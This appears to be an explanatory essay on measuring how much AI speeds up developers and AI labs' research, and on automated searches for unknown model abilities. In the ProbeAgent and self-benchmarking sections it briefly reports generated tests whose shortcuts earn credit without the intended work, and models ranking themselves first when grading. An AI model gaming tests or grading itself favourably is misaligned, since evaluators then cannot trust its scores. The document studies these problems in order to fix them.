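In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February, after more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

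METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

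Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six jobs and eight hours on each of the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer leaves those four jobs out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of their tasks without it. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

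METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but it is hard to say by how much, because the missing developers were those who expected to gain most from AI, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

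### Asking the staff

A survey is much quicker than a trial, and Anthropic has surveyed its staff on how much its models help them. LessWrong user wunan cites results from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, in which heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The mean is higher because a few people gave very large answers.

Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about four times from Claude Mythos Preview, and said it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of the figure, in which the AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in one hour. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

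The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

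In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing and how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate how much a model helps. In a survey of technical workers, also published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. An engineer who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours is 12 times faster, but she gains little if she would not otherwise have made it.

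A twelvefold gain for individuals could also produce a much smaller gain for the company. By the formula above, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the overall pace. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was also about a doubling, but it came from different evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions if AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR examined the question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November.

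thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a multiple of 1.7, but METR's figure of 1.9 also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

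This compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show alone that AI caused the change. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had started rising faster earlier, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can therefore make an index rise faster even if AI did no more of the research. METR also warned that the baseline period may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

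METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted.

If Anthropic made two years of progress in one, and 80% of the extra progress came from AI, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have made its research about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. It therefore matters whether a claim compares the current pace with the old pace or with what the pace would be now without AI.

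Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, which was about 100 pages long, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The assessment is still much better evidence than the Slack polls, because METR saw the data and reached its own conclusions, but readers have to take METR's explanation of the cause largely on trust.

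### Google's report and its executives

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, based on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The Russian technology site iXBT describes this evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

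The lab also tracks its progress with an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Google DeepMind did not find the difference statistically significant, but with only about half a year of data, that is weak evidence that the pace has not changed. The two companies' results are therefore closer than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest.

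That same week, Google released a video in which its co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. iXBT also quotes Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improving AI at Google DeepMind. He wrote on X that this process speeds up when the post-training team starts asking for a share of the new Gemini 4 Argon model's time instead of more chips. Both statements can be true even if research as a whole is not going faster.

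The October report attributed Argon's unusually good scores to investment and computing power, not to help from AI. Brin said the company would be a couple of models ahead by the time the video came out, so he may have had newer models in mind. Or he and Jain may have been more enthusiastic in public than the lab was in a safety report. Google DeepMind would have to publish the index scores for its later models to show which explanation is right.

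### What a trial can settle before the next model

METR's first trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, and by the following February METR already thought that developers were gaining more from AI. A trial like this cannot establish how much the newest model helps, but it can show how AI affected a particular group of people at the time and how accurately they judged that effect. Findings about people's judgment may hold for longer, although nobody has shown that developers who use today's agents misjudge their speed by as much as those in the trial did.

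Companies could get more current results by randomly giving some staff the new model while others keep the previous one. Fewer people would refuse to take part, because nobody would have to work without AI. The trial would measure how much the new model adds over the previous one, which customers need to know when deciding whether to upgrade, but it would not measure the total effect of AI.

A small trial is enough to test a claim of a very large speedup. Suppose about two-thirds of jobs take between 0.4 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. A simple trial would then need about 630 jobs to reliably detect a 20% saving in time. Adjusting for each job's expected difficulty, as METR did, would reduce that number. If the model makes the work ten times faster, 20 jobs would be enough, ten done with the model and ten without it. The estimate would be imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly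 four to 25 times faster, but it would clearly rule out the possibility that the model has no effect. If each job takes two weeks without the model, ten people could finish that half of the trial in two weeks.

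## Automated searches for unknown abilities

Every test described so far began with somebody naming an ability, such as building a website or designing a protein. People test abilities that they expect, fear or have seen in a demonstration, so they may never test for others. Researchers have tried to address this by having a model invent thousands of tests and by estimating statistically how much a search has missed.

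### One model tests another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a system in which one model, the proposer, invents tasks for another, the subject. Both can be the same model. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which at first holds only trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads part of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a short Python program, containing two tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule.
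2. It sees how the subject does on a first try, and can revise the program to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the family with its five closest neighbours in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Code grades answers that it can check exactly, and GPT-4o grades the rest. If at least 60% of attempts pass, the family enters the archive as a success. Otherwise it enters as a failure.

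The archive affects the next round because the proposer is prompted to do something different from what is already there. Lu and colleagues ran the loop for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models, then grouped the surviving families by similarity.

| Proposer | Subject | Families kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

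The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family kept. GPT-4o passed every family about legal texts but only 55% of those about advanced mathematics. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, passed 28% of its puzzle families, and on one logic puzzle it looped until it ran out of tokens. All these models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o failed some surprisingly basic tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. When told to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it left out the replacement.

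The showcased successes are less convincing. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top), but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid as both 3 and 5 units high, and the system recorded a success. In another, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online. The first ten clues are nearly identical to those of a famous puzzle from the 1960s, so memory may have helped.

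Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand because they found no good way to automate the choice. Paid participants called about 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and the model's picks often differed from the researchers'. The system can produce thousands of results cheaply, but people still have to work out which ones matter. Lu and colleagues recommend using it to supplement existing tests.

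### How far people agreed with the grader

The volunteers also checked a sample of the tasks that GPT-4o had set itself and considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automatic grader's with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of answers the grader passed that the volunteers also passed) and recall (the share of answers the volunteers passed that the grader also passed).

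The automatic grader and the volunteers agreed less often on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the automatic pass rate hardly changed, while the pass rate based on people's grades fell steeply. The grader may have been too lenient on hard tasks, or the volunteers may have made mistakes because they had at most two minutes for each task. Either way, the grades are least reliable on the tasks where an unexpected ability would be most interesting.

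The grader also rejected some correct answers. GPT-4o solved 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0 correctly, giving 1 and −2.5, and got no credit. Lu and colleagues suggest that the software sometimes misread the format of an answer.

### Later systems

Most successors have narrowed the search to make the results more trustworthy. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) covers only mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 78 skills in ten areas and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions. The paper's system, ACE, maps the skills by their descriptions, tests a few and predicts the scores of the rest from their neighbours. It then tests whichever skill would most reduce the total uncertainty. This saves money, but it assumes that similar skills have similar scores. An unexpected ability is likely to break that pattern, and ACE can only choose among skills that o4-mini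 has listed.

A manual check of 180 problems found that o4-mini had solved 172 correctly. Its own verification step caught seven of the eight wrong solutions but also rejected 14 correct ones. Many problems for the same skill were also very similar.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extended Lu and colleagues' task generator to develop new models and tasks together. The system discards any task that none of its models can solve. This removes broken tasks, but also sound ones that are too hard for the current models.

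Other successors look for failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions with checkable answers. Its search either moves to a new topic or tries variants of an earlier question. It chooses which question to build on next by adding a bonus to each question's record of producing failures. The bonus is β√(ln N / n), where n is how often the search has built on that question, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how strongly the search favours neglected questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the questions developed from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but this is a poor estimate of its ordinary error rate because the search was designed to find failures.

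The same group's newer system, ProbeAgent, does this for agents. When an agent fails, the system proposes a cause and builds new tasks that share the suspected cause but differ in other ways. For example, if an agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, the new task might be to query a database and save the result. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness.

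The system had time to test 119 of these explanations. In 48 cases, the error never recurred in a new task. In 20, it recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, the threshold for calling it a habit of the agent. In the rest, the error recurred less often or there were too few tests. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a general weakness. An agent that unexpectedly solves one task should likewise be tested on several others that need the same skill.

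ProbeAgent's results also suggest that automatically written tests need much stricter checking than Lu and colleagues gave theirs. In 1,451 attempts to build a test, 349 candidates failed a basic check that the reference solution would pass the test and that doing nothing would fail it. A reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had passed this check. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. Volunteers who read only a task's instructions and one answer, as in the 2025 study, would probably miss most such faults.

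### Shared blind spots

When GPT-4o tests itself, it may overlook the same things when proposing tasks as when attempting them. The third run in the table gives some evidence of this, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed kinds of task for GPT-4o that GPT-4o had not proposed for itself, including many about invented languages. Lu and colleagues also found that three shorter runs with different random seeds produced similar kinds of task. They see this as a sign that the method gives consistent results for a model, but the runs would also be similar if the proposer overlooked the same kinds of task each time.

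Tests that a model writes can favour that model too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. On average, each model ranked itself first. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places higher than the other two ranked it. When separate software graded the translations, so that Claude had only written the test, the gap was 0.09 places. Most of the languages had little training data, which made the models' texts repetitive and probably made the bias worse than it would be in English.

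Using a different model as the grader does not fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model graders overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate stronger models, because they fail to recognise right answers they could not have found. This is a serious weakness in a search for new abilities, because an older grader may mark a frontier model's answer wrong when no earlier model could have produced it.

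A panel of model judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If the errors of m judges have an average correlation r, the panel is equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Having experts check a few answers may therefore help more than enlarging the panel.

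Some abilities can't be assessed from a text reply, whoever grades it. Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single reply. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed 179 task families about quantum biology and the design of computing systems, and GPT-4o passed 88% of them according to the automatic grades. For open-ended designs like these, a pass may mean only that the grader judged the answer plausible. A model could also propose the task of designing a protein that binds a new target, but a laboratory would have to make the protein to test the design.

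Long tasks are too expensive to search in this way. The iPhone app run cost about $1,000, so 5,000 tasks at that price would cost $5 million. A cheap search also includes little elicitation, so its failures are weak evidence of what a model could do with better tools or more time.

### The Good-Turing estimate

A statistical method can partly answer the question of how much a search has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before as n₁/N, where N is the sample size and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

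Suppose a tester asks a model 200 times to name a theorem, and 30 theorems come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next answer is a new theorem is 30/200, or 15%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 answers at random. There is a 15% chance that its theorem would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

The estimate can be far off in a small sample. For N answers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the error at 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), with probability at least 1 − γ. With 200 answers and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 51%. With 20,000 answers, it is 3.6 points. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, and the error is usually much smaller.

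The 15% is the total probability of the unseen theorems, so it doesn't show how many there are. There could be 20 that each come up fairly often, or 20,000 that hardly ever do.

Evaluators have begun to apply this reasoning to failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that a system has met too few times to be reliable, as well as those it has never met. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of item not yet seen in testing. The bound holds even if testers use the results so far to decide when to stop, as they would normally want to do before a release.

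### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried to estimate the number of unseen items as well as their probability. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 theorems and 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and the diseases against a medical database. After merging different names for the same thing, they counted how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.

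Items that appear only once or twice suggest that others just missed appearing. Li and colleagues predict how many new items would appear in a further set of answers t times as large as the first. Their estimate is a weighted sum, h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k, where n_s is the number of items seen s times. The weights are h_s = −(−t)^s × P(B ≥ s), where B is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). They set t to 100, so for theorems they predict how many new items would appear in up to 60 million more answers.

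| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total of known theorems. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because GPT-4o had more training data. They conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know. For theorems, however, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

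Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what was in it. The predictions were accurate, but they reached at most three times beyond the visible data, not 100 times. At 100 times, small changes in the counts can change the estimate a lot. With k = 8, which worked best for most models, each item seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate and each item seen twice subtracts about 26. If ten items had turned up twice instead of once, the estimate would fall by about 340.

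Some of the estimates are impossible. Mistral 7B's estimated knowledge covers 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the estimate for theorems alone is higher than the estimate for theorems, lemmas, laws and similar results combined. Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80, but the formula makes them level off whatever the data. With k = 8, the weight on items seen once cannot exceed 8, however large t becomes.

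The figures also depend on how the researchers asked, rising with clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated 201 theorems can hardly be all it knew, and probably reflect its tendency to list the same famous ones. Asking it about specific theorems would test its knowledge better. The estimates are best read as predictions of what a model would list if given the same prompt many more times.

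### Why nobody can count unknown abilities yet

This method works well for theorems and diseases because they have names, and researchers can use a reference work to determine whether two names mean the same thing. Li and colleagues limit their claims to such items and note that even mathematical proof techniques would be hard to count.

Researchers have no agreed unit for counting abilities, so writing Python could count as one ability or thousands. The two searches of GPT-4o kept 1,330 and 2,873 task families. ProbeAgent sorted 961 failures into 505 groups under one rule and 23 under another. The Good-Turing estimate would also change with the rule, because it depends on how many kinds appear exactly once. Finer distinctions would produce more of these kinds and make the search look less complete.

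An archive can also keep growing without becoming much more diverse. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search for recommendations in which, as in Lu and colleagues' system, a model decides whether each new entry is novel. The archive kept growing, but its diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. Lu and colleagues' filter was still accepting about 20% of proposals as new after 5,000 rounds. They take this to mean that there was more to discover about GPT-4o, but the filter may just have been accepting finer variations of earlier proposals.

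That 20% is not a Good-Turing estimate either, because the estimate requires independent draws from a fixed source, and the proposer in an automated search changes what it proposes as the archive grows. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that learn from their own discoveries. Good-Turing describes the variety in one batch from a fixed generator, but not how much remains undiscovered over the whole search.

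Late in a search, when real discoveries are rare, mistakes can outnumber them among the accepted proposals. Suppose 1,000 proposals contain ten real discoveries, and the checker accepts all ten along with 2% of the rest. It will also accept about 20 mistakes, so two-thirds of the proposals it accepts will be wrong. With the same checker, only a small share would be wrong early in the search, when real discoveries are common.

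Even with an agreed unit, the source would soon change. A new prompt, tool or harness can give a model abilities that no amount of sampling from the old setup would reveal. Claude's protein designs, for example, depended on specialist programs that it could install and run. Good-Turing also measures how often something new would come up, so a dangerous ability that almost no one asks for would barely affect the estimate.

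The method is more useful for the narrower question of how likely the next request is to produce a kind of failure not yet seen. To estimate this, a developer could take a random sample of real requests during a limited release and classify the failures by a fixed list of rules. The estimate would apply only to those users, that version of the model and that set of tools, so the developer would need a new sample after changing any of them.
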